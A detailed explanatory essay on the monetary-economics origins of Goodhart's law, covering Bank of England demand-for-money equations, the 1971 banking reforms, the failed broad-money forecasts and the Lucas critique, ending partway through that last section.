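# What Goodhart's 1975 monetary observation and Campbell's law claimed, and what their evidence supports

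## Background: money, its measurement, and what a central bank wanted from it

Goodhart's law is a saying about the numbers people use to judge and steer things. Its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who made a remark about monetary statistics in 1975. The closely related Campbell's law is named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in the same decade about the social statistics that governments use in decisions. Writers often treat the two laws as one. The blog post *Every attempt to manage academia makes it worse*, for instance, lists them as different names for one familiar phenomenon and attributes Strathern's wording to Goodhart.

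Read literally, the sentence covers every measure that anyone aims at. Did Goodhart or Campbell claim anything so general, and what evidence did they have for what they did claim? Answering this for Goodhart takes a little monetary economics, because his remark grew out of a practical problem at the Bank of England, which hoped to use an estimated equation to control the quantity of money in Britain.

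### Counting money

Money is whatever people generally accept in payment. Cash qualifies, and so does a bank balance that its owner can spend at once. Other assets are harder to classify. A deposit that requires a week's notice cannot be spent today, but its owner can turn it into spendable money by next week and may plan accordingly. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, a research paper that the Bank published in 1970, added that the set of assets people accept in payment has changed in the past and could change again.

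Statisticians therefore publish several totals, which economists call monetary aggregates. M1, or narrow money, is cash plus the deposits that people can spend at once. Broad money adds deposits that are slightly harder to spend. The main British version, £M3, is cash plus nearly all sterling bank deposits, including those that pay interest. (Earlier papers use M3, which has a slightly wider definition.) The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, was publishing five aggregates by 1971. Ben Bernanke, a later chairman, said the alternative definitions arose because banks kept introducing accounts that blurred the old distinctions (*Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve*, 2006).

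A central bank cares about these totals because they are connected with spending. Nominal income is the value of what a country produces in a year at that year's prices. It equals real income (Y), the volume of output, multiplied by the price level (P). Velocity (V) is nominal income divided by a monetary aggregate, so its value depends on which aggregate is used. If nominal income is £100 billion, broad money is £40 billion and M1 is £20 billion, the velocity of broad money is 2.5 and the velocity of M1 is 5.

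Rearranging the definition gives the identity

MV = PY

which is true whatever happens, since V is by definition PY/M. For that reason it predicts nothing on its own. Suppose the money stock M rises by 10%. Nominal income may rise by 10% with velocity unchanged. Or nominal income may stay where it was while velocity falls by about 9%, because people simply hold the extra money. The identity fits both outcomes equally well. It becomes a forecast only when someone adds a claim about velocity, for example that it is constant, or that it moves in a way one can work out beforehand. Even then it forecasts only the product PY, and leaves open how much of the change is higher prices and how much is higher output.

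### The demand for money

To predict velocity, economists asked how much money people want to hold. Holding money is convenient, since the holder can buy things without first selling an asset. It also has a cost, namely the interest that the same funds would earn elsewhere. The standard model, as Bernanke describes it, relates money holdings to income and to this opportunity cost. A simple version of such a demand-for-money function is

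log(M/P) = a + b log(Y) − c r

The left-hand side contains M/P, the money stock divided by the price level, which economists call real balances. If all prices and wages doubled, people would need twice as many pounds to make the same purchases, and M/P would stay the same. In his 1974 Bank of England paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Graham Hacche called this prediction one of the least disputed in monetary theory.

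The coefficient b is the income elasticity, the percentage by which real balances rise when real income rises by 1%. In theory, it could be above or below one. Goodhart and Crockett noted that convenience is something of a luxury, which suggests that richer people hold more money in proportion to their income. They also noted that larger transactions allow economies in managing cash, which suggests that richer people hold proportionately less.

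The interest rate r is the return on an alternative to money, such as a Treasury bill (a short-term loan to the government), written as a fraction, so 6% is 0.06. The minus sign means that people hold less money when the alternative pays more, and c measures how much less. Because the equation uses r itself rather than its logarithm, a rise of one percentage point reduces money holdings by the same proportion whatever the starting rate. Hacche's reason for preferring this form was that a doubling of the rate from 1% to 2% is unlikely to have the same effect as a doubling from 10% to 20%. The Bank's equations actually used log(1 + r), which is almost equal to r when r is small.

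The constant a stands for everything the equation leaves out, such as payment habits and the kinds of account on offer. The versions that economists estimate also include an error term and usually a lag, because people take time to rearrange their finances.

The link with velocity is easiest to see when b equals one. The equation then rearranges to

log(V) = −a + c r

so velocity rises with the interest rate, by an amount that c fixes. Velocity does not have to be constant for money to be informative about income. It has to follow the interest rate in a known way, and a has to stay put.

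### A worked example

Take some invented numbers. Let b = 1 and c = 2, let the money stock be £40 billion, and let the interest rate be 6%. Forecasters expect prices to rise by 5% over the coming year and real income by 3%, so that nominal income grows by about 8%. At an unchanged interest rate, people would want to hold about 8% more money. The central bank wants money to grow by only 6%. It therefore needs a rate high enough to take 2% off the demand for money:

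0.06 = 0.05 + 0.03 − 2 × (change in r)

The change in r is 0.01, or one percentage point. The bank raises the rate to 7% and expects a money stock of £42.4 billion at the end of the year.

Now suppose that a rises by 0.05 during the year. At any given level of income, prices and interest rates, people want to hold about 5% more money than the equation predicts, perhaps because banks have begun to offer better terms on deposits. With the rate at 7%, money grows by about 11% instead of 6% and ends the year near £44.5 billion.

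Even if the statisticians have counted every deposit correctly, officials cannot tell from that figure alone why the total is above £42.4 billion. Spending may be growing faster than the forecasters expected, in which case a higher interest rate is probably the right response. Or people may have moved savings out of bonds and into deposits without intending to spend more, in which case velocity has fallen and the extra money is harmless. To bring the total back down, the bank would then have to raise the rate by another two and a half points, to 9.5%, and would squeeze borrowers unnecessarily.

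The answer also depends heavily on c, which economists did not know very well. Goodhart and Crockett surveyed the published estimates, most of them American, and found interest elasticities between −0.1 and −1.0. A rise in the interest rate from 4% to 4.4% goes with a fall in money holdings of 1% at the weak end of that range and 10% at the strong end. The estimates differed partly because studies defined money differently and used different interest rates. The invented value c = 2 gives an elasticity of −0.12 at a rate of 6%, close to the weak end. With an elasticity of −1.0, the central bank would need a rise of about an eighth of a point instead of a whole point.

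Lags make it even harder to control the money stock. If only a quarter of the public's response arrives within three months, interest rates must rise by four points to cut the money stock by 2% in that time. The Bank knew this. In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) reproduced an internal assessment he wrote in early 1971, in which he warned that close control in any one quarter would require "really violent interest rate variations". He thought control was feasible over the medium term, with rate changes that were large by past standards but not out of the question.

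### Instrument, intermediate target and goal

An instrument is something the authorities can set more or less directly, which in the example is the interest rate. An intermediate target is a variable they try to steer with the instrument because they believe it leads to what they want, here the money stock. The final goal is what they want, here low inflation. Gordon Richardson, the Governor of the Bank of England, distinguished the target from the goal in his lecture *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978). He said that hitting a monetary target was "not an end of policy in itself" and listed the real objectives as growth, employment, stable prices and a prudent balance of payments. The Bank tried to manage the monetary aggregates by bringing about changes in interest rates.

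A central bank had two reasons to look at money rather than simply set the interest rate by watching inflation. First, monetary policy takes a long time to affect most kinds of spending, so a central bank that waits for inflation to respond learns of its mistakes late. Second, the interest rate had become a poor guide to how tight policy was. A borrower who pays 10% and expects prices to rise by 4% a year bears a real cost of about 6%. If the same borrower expects prices to rise by 12%, the real cost is about minus 2%. Nobody can observe those expectations. In the Bank of England lecture, Richardson said that accelerating inflation had swung the argument towards a quantity of money as the better indicator.

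A policy of this kind rests on two relations. The first runs from the interest rate to the money stock and is described by the demand-for-money function. The second runs from the money stock to nominal income and eventually to prices, and it depends on velocity. Velocity can be derived from the demand-for-money function, so a shift in *a* disrupts both relations. The central bank misses its target, and the target becomes a worse guide to inflation. Even before Britain had monetary targets, Goodhart and Crockett warned that basing policy almost automatically on a simple indicator would bring "a hardening of the arteries of judgment".

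### The dispute over stability

Around 1970, a central disagreement between Keynesians and monetarists was whether the demand for money was stable enough for this purpose. They differed over what people treat as a substitute for money. Keynesians thought that short-term financial assets came very close. If the authorities squeezed the money supply, people would hold less money and more of these substitutes, so interest rates would rise only a little and a rise in velocity would offset most of the squeeze. The Radcliffe Report of 1959, from a British committee of inquiry into the monetary system, took roughly this view and concluded that the money supply was not a critical factor. Monetarists, the best known of whom was the American economist Milton Friedman, thought that money had no especially close substitute. In their view, a person short of money was as likely to put off buying a washing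 machine as to sell a bond, so a squeeze on money would reduce spending. The IEA's *The Friedman Factor* (2017), a retrospective from a free-market think tank in London, quotes Friedman's generalisation that "changes in the velocity of circulation proceed slowly". But he thought the link between money and spending was loose from month to month. In a 1970 lecture reprinted in *Money, Inflation and the Constitutional Position of the Central Bank*, he gave this as his main reason for wanting money to grow at a fixed, steady rate.

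By 1970, statistical work had ruled out the extreme positions on both sides. Goodhart and Crockett concluded that money holdings responded to interest rates, contradicting the strictest monetarism, but not nearly enough to make monetary policy useless. It was less clear how reliable the equations were. An American study by David Laidler accounted for 99% of the variation in the level of money holdings, but only 51% of the variation in their changes from one period to the next. Money and income had both grown for decades, and two series that share a trend will fit each other well even if the connection between them is weak.

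Money and income had also risen together partly because policy let money follow income. The British authorities had for years tried to keep interest rates steady. When incomes rose and people sold government bonds to obtain more money, the authorities bought some of the bonds, which supplied the money. Goodhart and Crockett noted that stable velocity in the past was no guarantee for the future "if the authorities chose to alter the rules of the game". Britain changed these rules in 1971, and the equations for broad money soon failed.

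### Three questions for any such law

It helps to ask the same three questions about the popular saying and about Goodhart's and Campbell's own statements before comparing them or taking that failure as proof of the saying.

The law could refer to any of three failures. In the worked example, the count of deposits stayed accurate, but its relation to income and interest rates shifted. The count itself can also become inaccurate, for example if banks move deposits off their books on the day they report. Finally, the activity being measured may get worse as people try to improve the number. Evidence for one of these failures is not necessarily evidence for the others.

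A relation might fail because the authorities use it to control something, because someone attaches a reward to a figure, or because of a development that would have come anyway, such as a new type of bank account. A relation that breaks down while a target is in force supports the law only if the target, or the attempt to reach it, contributed to the breakdown.

The popular version of the law doesn't specify whether a measure always, usually or only sometimes stops being useful once it becomes a target, so most readers take it to mean every measure. A single measure that stays useful as a target refutes the claim that this always happens, but not the claim that it usually does. Testing the weaker claim requires a count of cases, including those in which nothing went wrong.

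## 1970 to 1975: the British money figures and the sentence Goodhart drew from them

### The equations of 1970 and 1972

The regularity behind Goodhart's sentence was a demand-for-money function that he had helped to estimate. In their 1970 paper, Goodhart and Crockett fitted equations for M1 to 56 quarters of British data, from late 1955 to the autumn of 1969. For broad money they had only 26 quarters, because the official figures began in 1963. They assumed that people's desired stock of money depended on income and an interest rate, and that each quarter people closed a fixed fraction of the gap between the money they held and the money they wanted.

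Lionel Price, another economist at the Bank, estimated the same kind of equation on revised data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom: a further investigation* (1972). His samples ended in 1969 for M1 and in 1970 for broad money. The table gives the long-run interest elasticities from both studies, with Goodhart and Crockett's figures as Hacche later reproduced them. The short rate is what local authorities paid on three-month loans. The long rate is the yield on Consols, government bonds with no repayment date.

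| Study | Interest rate used | M1 | Broad money (M3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart and Crockett | short | −1.05 | −0.21 |
| Goodhart and Crockett | long | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Price | short | −1.30 | −0.09 |
| Price | long | −0.67 | −0.19 |

All the elasticities are negative, as theory predicts, but their sizes are much less settled. For broad money, revised data and a slightly later sample cut both elasticities by more than half. To reduce broad money by 2% in the long run, starting from a short rate of 7%, the Bank would have needed to raise the rate to about 7.7% on the earlier estimate and about 8.6% on the later one.

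The estimates became stranger when the economists tried to separate the effects of prices and real income on money holdings. Prices and real income had risen together so steadily that Price found a correlation of 0.99 between them, which made it almost impossible to estimate either effect on its own. In one of his M1 equations, a 1% rise in prices eventually raised money holdings by 17%, while a 1% rise in real income lowered them by more than 2%. Nobody believed these estimates. Goodhart and Crockett had met the same problem in one of their equations for broad money, which implied that people held less money as they grew richer.

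Price got more sensible results by treating persons and companies separately. Persons held about 65% of broad money, and their equation gave long-run elasticities of 2.3 for real income, 0.9 for prices and −0.3 for the yield on Consols. Companies held about 25%. They adjusted faster and responded to the short-term interest rate, with an elasticity of −0.36, but the coefficients in their equation changed noticeably whenever he changed the sample period. He also noted that these were not strictly demand equations. The authorities had supplied money whenever they bought bonds to steady interest rates, so an equation fitted to such data reflects both the public's behaviour and the Bank's.

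Even so, Price concluded that equations of this type explained past movements in money well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". He had presented an early version in Barcelona in September 1971, the same month the Bank changed the rules that had applied throughout the period his data covered.

### The case against credit ceilings

The demand-for-money function had entered British policy through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which supported sterling after the devaluation of 1967 and used the function to decide how much credit a borrowing country might create. Goodhart (1997) described the method in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career. The IMF and the government first agreed on forecasts of output, prices and interest rates. The function used these forecasts to estimate how much money people would want to hold. Subtracting the money expected to arrive from overseas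 gave a ceiling for domestic credit expansion, and a country had to stay below it to receive the next part of its loan. When Goodhart joined the Bank in 1968, his first task was to explain this method to colleagues and outsiders, many of whom disliked it.

The Bank then saw that the function might help it replace the ceilings on bank lending. The authorities had restricted lending by the main banks more or less continuously since 1939. John Fforde, a senior official at the Bank, thought that the restrictions made banking less efficient and that they worked less and less well because borrowers and lenders found ways round the banks. But if the ceilings went, something else had to restrain the growth of money. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, as the 1970 results suggested, the Bank could control the growth of money by moving interest rates.

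Treasury officials worried that lending would surge, but they relented after long discussions, mainly in 1970. Goodhart called his work "one argument" that the Bank used against the controls, and Fforde's case did not depend on it. The ceilings might well have ended even without any estimated equations.

The Bank also had to decide which aggregate to watch. Goodhart recalled that the equations for M1 and for broad money had both looked quite stable. The Bank preferred broad money largely because it could trace growth in that aggregate to the banks' assets, such as loans to companies and to the government. A bank that makes a loan credits the borrower's account, so new lending shows up as new deposits.

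### Competition and Credit Control

The Bank published its proposals, *Competition and Credit Control*, in May 1971, and they took effect that September. They ended ceilings on lending. The London and Scottish clearing banks, the large high-street banks that handled most cheques, gave up their agreements on interest rates. All banks now had to hold reserve assets equal to 12½% of the relevant deposits, whereas previously only the clearing banks had to meet fixed cash and liquidity ratios.

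The end of the cartel affected the money figures most. Until then the clearing banks had all paid the same rate on deposit accounts, 2% below Bank rate, the official rate set by the Bank of England. A company with a large sum to deposit could usually earn more elsewhere. During the 1960s such money had gone to less restricted banks, including subsidiaries that the clearing banks had set up to take it, or had left the banking system altogether. As Hacche explained, the clearing banks could now compete for it. They kept something close to the old formula for deposits under £10,000, offered more on larger ones, and bid for the largest in the wholesale money markets.

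One of their new instruments was the certificate of deposit, or CD, a receipt for a large deposit that its owner can sell before the deposit matures. Other banks had issued CDs in sterling since 1968, and the clearing banks joined them soon after the reform. Between September 1971 and the end of 1972, the CDs held by the private sector outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million, a little over 5% of broad money. The other wholesale deposits were probably more important, but the statistics did not distinguish them from ordinary savings by interest rate.

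The banks tied overdraft rates to their own base rates, which they changed only occasionally, while the rates they paid for wholesale deposits moved with the market every day. The most creditworthy companies paid 1% above base rate. If base rate was 7%, such a company could borrow at 8%. If a sudden squeeze then pushed the rate on CDs to 9%, the company could borrow £1 million, buy a CD from another bank and earn £10,000 a year. Bank lending and broad money would each rise by £1 million, although nobody had bought any goods or intended to.

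People in the City called this round-tripping. It became possible several times in 1972 and 1973. Even when the margin was too narrow for a profit, a company that feared the return of lending ceilings could draw its overdraft at little cost and keep the proceeds on deposit. Hacche thought that arbitrage had caused sharp quarterly movements in broad money but had probably not affected its longer-run growth. He had tried an equation that included arbitrage as an explanation for the growth, but rejected it because it attributed an implausibly large share of the increase to arbitrage.

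### Ten quarters of forecasts

By early 1974 the Bank could check its equations against two and a half years of new data. Since the reform, M1 had grown by about 20% and broad money by about 75%. Companies' holdings of broad money had doubled.

Hacche re-estimated the equations on data from the end of 1963 to September 1971, the last quarter before the reform, and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. He used changes from quarter to quarter so that a shared upward trend would not make the fit look better than it was. With the variables in levels, nearly every coefficient had looked significant and the best equation had accounted for 98% of the variation, but in changes the equation for total broad money accounted for 56%. The equations in levels also forecast worse, often much worse. The relationship was probably weaker, even before the reform, than the early results suggested.

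The equation for broad money predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of these, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, the typical size of its errors in the period used to fit it. If the equation had still been valid, errors that large should have occurred in about one quarter in twenty. The equation for companies did about as badly, missing by more than 11% in the third quarter of 1973.

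This test was lenient because Hacche used the actual figures for income, prices and interest rates in each forecast, along with the actual money stock of the previous quarter. The errors therefore could not build up from one quarter to the next or result from bad forecasts of the economy.

The M1 equation did much better, with two significant errors in ten quarters. Goodhart later described it as "well-behaved and stable", while Hacche called the results satisfactory only in comparison with the rest. M1 had always been harder to predict, with a standard error of 1.35% against 0.95% for broad money, so a larger miss counted as acceptable. If the equation were still correct and the errors were independent, two significant errors in ten quarters would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The evidence therefore does not show that the M1 equation had failed, though it had not performed especially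 well.

Velocity's movements agreed with the forecasts. Interest rates rose over the period, which should have raised velocity. The velocity of M1 did rise, but the velocity of broad money fell steeply, unlike anything earlier in the sample.

### Hacche's repair

Hacche thought that the equation had left something out. It contained the interest rate that people gave up by holding money, but not the rate that money itself earned. Adding the deposit rate, r_d, to the function from the previous section gives

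log(M/P) = a + b log(Y) − c r + d r_d

where d measures how strongly people respond to the return on deposits. Before 1971 the clearing banks' deposit rate was Bank rate less 2%, and market rates stayed fairly close to Bank rate. If r had been exactly equal to Bank rate, then r_d would have been r − 0.02, and the equation would have become

log(M/P) = (a − 0.02d) + b log(Y) − (c − d) r

An economist can use data from those years to estimate c − d, but not c and d separately, because the two rates never moved independently. This simplified case helps to explain why Hacche found no significant effect of deposit rates before the reform. It also shows how an equation could fit well for years and then suddenly fail. Once banks could raise r_d without a change in Bank rate, d mattered on its own, and economists could not estimate it from the old data.

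To test the idea, Hacche extended the sample to the end of 1972 and added the interest rate on three-month CDs from the last quarter of 1971 onwards, setting it at zero before then. Without the CD rate, the longer sample produced an equation in which money holdings never settled down after a disturbance, which makes no economic sense. Adding the rate made the equation reasonable again, with a long-run income elasticity close to one. His coefficients imply that a rise in the CD rate from 8% to 9% would eventually increase the demand for broad money by about 6%, so the new competition for deposits could plausibly have had a very large effect.

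He then forecast the five quarters from the start of 1973. The repaired equation for total broad money made one significant error, compared with three for the old equation. The repaired equation for companies now tended to predict too much. He did not try to repair the equation for persons. Their holdings had followed the old equation until early 1973 and then drifted away from it, a delay he found hard to explain if the cause was a reform in 1971.

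Hacche added the CD rate only after the failure, which limits what the repair can prove. He tried four versions of the new variable and chose among them partly by how well they forecast. All the information about its effect came from five quarters when a tax loophole, closed in the 1973 budget, had made CDs unusually attractive. Adding the CD rate also changed the other coefficients, which he took as a sign that it could not account for the whole failure.

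He had better evidence from Canada. A 1967 law had ended the Canadian banks' interest-rate cartel and removed several restrictions on them, and over the next two years the Canadian aggregates had departed from past experience in much the same way. The comparison helps explain why the British equation failed, because Canada had deregulated its banks several years before central banks began to publish monetary targets.

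Hacche ended by warning against confidence in stable demand-for-money relations when the regulations affecting banks are changing. The Bank published this warning a year before the Sydney conference. It was based on the same figures as Goodhart's observation, but it was narrower and named a specific cause.

### Too much demand or too much supply?

Two other economists, M. J. Artis and M. K. Lewis, argued in *The Banker* in March 1974 that the demand for money had not shifted. In their view, an excess supply of money had pushed the economy off its money demand curve.

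A burst of lending could do this. When a bank lends, the borrower spends the money, and the recipient may hold the deposit for a while without having decided to hold more money in general. If lending grows fast enough, total deposits can exceed what people would choose to hold at current incomes and interest rates. As people gradually spend the excess, incomes and prices rise until people want to hold the existing money stock, and the old equation fits again. On this account, the equation's failure in 1972 and 1973 would have been a warning of inflation.

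Hacche answered in a footnote with four objections. He saw no sign of an excess in M1, and for most of the period he saw none in persons' holdings. If companies were holding money they did not want, he found it odd that they kept borrowing more from the banks and invested less than most people expected. And the authorities did not control the money stock directly. They influenced interest rates and let the public decide how much money to hold, so he could not see how an excess supply would have arisen.

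The point about companies is a good one, but the argument from M1 is weaker than it looks, because someone with too much in a current account can move the surplus to an interest-bearing deposit the same day. M1 then returns to normal, while the excess remains in broad money. Mills and Wood (1975), in *Money Substitutes and Monetary Policy in the United Kingdom 1923 to 1974*, argued that M1 was therefore nearly always determined by demand, and that monetary policy showed up in broad money instead. So the contrast between the two aggregates, which so struck Goodhart, fits both explanations.

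Hacche's last objection leaves out the role of banks. In a lecture more than thirty years later, *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, Goodhart (2007) argued that shocks to money do not all come from the demand side, because most money is bank liabilities and banks change their willingness to lend. The removal of lending ceilings in 1971 is an obvious event that could have changed it.

Later events gave the excess-supply view some support. Broad money growth surged and fell back, and inflation then did the same, which persuaded most British monetarists that broad money was the aggregate to watch. Goodhart attributed a large part of the breakdown to the new competition for deposits, but in the memoir he also conceded that policy in 1972 and 1973 had been "far too weak". The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence from those years is not enough to determine how much each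 contributed.

Mills and Wood also give a reason to qualify the word "collapse". They fitted a single demand function for broad money to annual data from 1923 to 1974, using a substitute series for the years before official figures began, and obtained a good fit across depression, war and the first three years of the new regime. They were testing whether the growth of other financial institutions had made monetary policy useless, and did not look for a break in 1971. Three bad years have little effect on a fit to about fifty, so an economist studying the century could reasonably call the relation durable in the same year that an official forecasting the next quarter found it worthless.

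### The sentence

The Reserve Bank of Australia held a conference on monetary economics in Sydney in July 1975, and the published volume contains two papers by Goodhart, "Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street" and "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". The law first appeared in "Problems of Monetary Management", according to a note in *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia*, which covers 1969 to 1990. Goodhart himself refers readers to his 1984 book of collected essays, which reprints that paper. Writers who quote the law sometimes cite the wrong paper. For example, Young (2025), *goodharts law or duck shoving*, a blog post about hospital waiting lists, lists "Monetary Relationships" in its references.

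The conference took place in 1975, but the Reserve Bank published the papers in 1976, after their authors had revised them. The notes to the reprint in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, cite articles from 1976 and 1980. People usually quote the text from page 96 of that book, which is therefore a later version of the paper Goodhart took to Sydney.

In that version "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart himself called this Goodhart's Law, as a joke. In the memoir he cited the same page but worded the law differently, saying that whenever a government "seeks to rely on" a previously observed regularity for control purposes, that regularity "will collapse". An encyclopedia entry he wrote some years later, *Goodhart's law*, returns to "will tend to collapse".

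In both versions, a regularity collapses, meaning a relation between variables observed in past data. In the British case, this was the relation of broad money to income, prices and interest rates. Whether deposits were counted correctly is a separate question. The statisticians had some trouble with items in transit between banks, and Hacche thought this might explain an odd result in a single quarter, such as the first of 1973 or of 1974. He did not offer it as a reason for the long run of forecasts that were too low. Broad money really did grow by about 75%. Round-tripping comes closest to a corrupted count, since it inflated the total with deposits that had little to do with spending, but even those deposits existed.

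Goodhart's sentence applies only to regularities used for control. A central bank puts pressure on the regularity between money and income when it raises interest rates to reduce the money stock and expects income to follow, whereas an economist who only forecasts income from the money stock does not. In that sentence, Goodhart does not mention people being rewarded for reaching a figure or punished for missing it, or explain why the regularity should break down.

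"Any" makes the claim cover every regularity, but "tend to" makes it a claim about what usually happens, or about a force that other forces may resist. A single relation that survives being used for control would refute the memoir's wording but not the 1984 wording, so it is a little surprising that Goodhart dropped the hedge when he quoted himself.

### The aggregate that broke down worst

Goodhart had also been comparing Britain with other countries. In the memoir he recalled that demand-for-money functions had performed badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The function that failed worst, he wrote, was almost always the one for the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its "preferred monetary indicator". He said he had based the footnote on this observation.

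A pattern across countries is more interesting evidence than the British breakdown alone. Inflation and wild interest rates might upset every monetary relation in a country, but they would not obviously affect most the one that officials were watching. If the chosen aggregate fared worst in country after country, choosing it might have contributed to the breakdown.

In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart told the same story about "the chosen targets". He wrote that central banks, including Britain's, had begun to adopt monetary targets in the early 1970s, and that by 1975 the relations had broken down most severely for the targeted aggregates. The dates in his own memoir conflict with this. According to the memoir, Germany's Bundesbank was the first central bank to publish a monetary target, in 1974. The Federal Reserve followed in 1975 and the British government in 1976. The failures he had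 observed came between 1972 and 1974, and almost all involved aggregates that central banks watched and preferred but had not yet publicly committed to hitting.

The memoir is earlier and fits the chronology, so it deserves more trust on this point. Neither account was written at the time, and they differ in small details. The memoir attributes a joke about central banks and the monetary aggregates, "they left us", to Governor Crow of the Bank of Canada, while the encyclopedia entry attributes a slightly different version to Governor Bouey.

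The comparison is also hard to check because the memoir names only one foreign study, Stephen Goldfeld's work on the United States, and neither account lists the countries, the aggregates or the sizes of the errors. "Almost always" implies a count, but Goodhart gives no numbers.

Even a full list would not correct for how central banks chose their aggregates. According to the encyclopedia entry, each tended to pick the one whose relation with national income had been the most stable so far. The most stable of several past relations owes some of its stability to luck, so it should be expected to become less stable later, even if nobody uses the aggregate for anything. Selection alone could therefore produce the pattern Goodhart noticed, without any effect from control. But in Britain the Bank had preferred broad money mainly because of its link with bank lending, so this explanation works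 less well for the country he knew best.

### How well the evidence fits the sentence

Did pressure for control break the British relation? Britain had no monetary target between 1971 and 1973, so no official had promised a figure for broad money, and no banker gained or lost by it. The Bank did use broad money to judge monetary conditions, and it moved interest rates partly in response to money growth. Rates reached 13% by the autumn of 1973. According to the equation, high rates should have slowed the growth of money, but the errors were all on the side of more money than it predicted.

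The Bank's reliance on the relation helped cause its failure. Officials believed that the demand for money was stable, and used this belief to argue for removing the ceilings and the cartel. The banks then competed for deposits, and the equation failed. But the direct cause was deregulation, which would have had the same effect on deposits if the Bank had carried it out purely for efficiency, as Canada's experience suggests. A law about control would require the act of controlling to affect the relation itself, and here it was only one of the reasons for the reform.

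The 1973 oil shock, sometimes cited as a cause of the monetary disorder of those years, cannot explain how it began in Britain. The equation for broad money was already significantly wrong in the last quarter of 1971, two years before the oil price jumped. Goodhart did list the shock, along with the surge in inflation and the property boom and bust, among the disturbances that might have weakened any such relation. Oil is a more plausible cause in countries whose equations failed only in 1974.

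The contrast between M1 and broad money does not show whether the Bank's reliance on a relation caused it to break. The Bank relied on the broad money relation, which broke, and paid less attention to the M1 relation, which held, but the two aggregates also differ in composition. Broad money includes the interest-bearing deposits for which banks began to compete in 1971, and M1 mostly excludes them. If Hacche's explanation is right, the broad relation would have failed and the narrow one survived whichever the Bank had preferred. Separating the effect of use from the effect of composition would require a broad aggregate that the authorities ignored, or a narrow one that they tried to control.

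Something closer to direct pressure came at the end of 1973, when Edward Heath, the prime minister, wanted monetary growth reduced without a further rise in interest rates. The Bank responded with a scheme, which its staff nicknamed the corset, to restrain the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. In the next quarter broad money grew much more slowly, and Hacche's repaired equation significantly overpredicted its growth. Goodhart's sentence describes this kind of event, but this was a single quarter, in which industry was on short-time working and the income figures were provisional. Hacche would not attribute the error to the scheme with any certainty.

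The evidence from before the Sydney conference supports the fairly modest claim that a relation estimated under one set of banking rules failed when the rules changed, and that officials had been wrong to assume it would carry over. Goodhart's international comparison suggests a more general pattern, but it is reported in too little detail to establish that all regularities tend to break down, let alone to establish a rule about measures.

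### What Goodhart made of it afterwards

Goodhart has never claimed much more than this for the original remark. In the memoir he called it "a jocular footnote" and found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on it. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, which the book's author quotes in Radix UK's *Big data*, an article about targets in public services, he contrasted the fame of "a throwaway line in a speech" with the neglect of his academic articles. In the encyclopedia entry he wrote that the line was meant to be humorous and was based only on "some limited empirical observation". He contrasted this with the Lucas critique, a theoretical argument by the American economist Robert Lucas about why relations shift when policy changes.

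In the same entry, however, he wrote that the idea's general validity was clear, and he extended it beyond the 1975 sentence. He argued that people affected by a target usually have a reason to adjust their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities have their own reasons to report success and may ignore manipulation they notice. The British figures of 1971 to 1973 offer no evidence for these claims about incentives, since there was no target to meet. He also described Strathern's wording as a restatement of the same concept, which counts against the argument that the popular version misrepresents him.

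Goodhart's views on policy were more favourable to targets than the popular version of his law suggests. The breakdown of the equation for broad money left him unwilling to support a rigid rule under which a monetary target alone would decide policy. But he saw advantages in publishing a numerical forecast of how the aggregates should grow if the government's plans for national income worked out. Officials could treat a departure from it as a reason to investigate. Christopher Dow, then the Bank's chief economist, was considerably more sceptical, and Goodhart remembered draft after draft of the Governor's speeches being rewritten partly to reconcile their views. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that Goodhart could not have opposed targets in general, given his job, but his recommendations are better evidence, because central bankers sometimes disapprove of what their institutions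 do. Much later he advised on the law that introduced inflation targeting in New Zealand in 1989, according to another post on the same blog, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*.

Goodhart still thought the money figures were useful. In the 2007 lecture he said that people had credited him "without much justification" with undermining monetarism, and he complained that central banks now paid the aggregates too little attention. He argued that the figures are informative because the demand-for-money function makes errors. If it fitted perfectly, anyone who knew income, inflation and interest rates could work out the money stock, and the published figure would add nothing. When money grows faster than the function predicts, he argued, an official should ask whether people want to hold more of it, in which case no action is needed, or whether banks have become readier to lend, in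 which case spending and inflation are likely to follow. He admitted that it is hard to know at the time which is happening. Hacche had disagreed with Artis and Lewis about this in 1974, when all three were trying to explain the same surge in broad money.

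## 1973 to 1976: the Lucas critique and other reasons a relation can vanish

In his 1975 sentence, Goodhart gave no reason why a regularity should collapse when somebody uses it for control. Robert Lucas had already given one in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper he presented at a conference in 1973 but did not publish until 1976. Lucas wrote that nearly everything in the essay was already implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight. He thought it worth spelling out because people had begun to take seriously a case for permanent inflation that rested entirely on statistical models.

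### What an estimated coefficient contains

To compare policies, economists of the time estimated equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices from past data, then used them to simulate alternative future paths for taxes or the money supply. This procedure assumes that the equations' coefficients stay the same whichever path the government chooses.

Lucas argued that coefficients estimated under one policy rule would not hold under another. A policy rule is the regular way in which the authorities act, whether or not anyone has written it down. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine and a family deciding how much to save must each form a view of future prices and taxes, and that view depends on the rule. An estimated coefficient therefore partly reflects what people expected under the old rule, which a new rule changes. It also reflects their preferences and the technology available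 to them, which a change of policy does not alter.

A model with this defect can still forecast well. Lucas noted that forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted the constant whenever recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction. He thought this was sensible and praised the results. But accurate forecasts of the next quarter, achieved by repeatedly adjusting the equations, are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of an untried policy. The Bank of England had moved from forecasting to judging a new policy in 1971, when it used equations fitted under the old banking rules to judge how money would behave under new ones.

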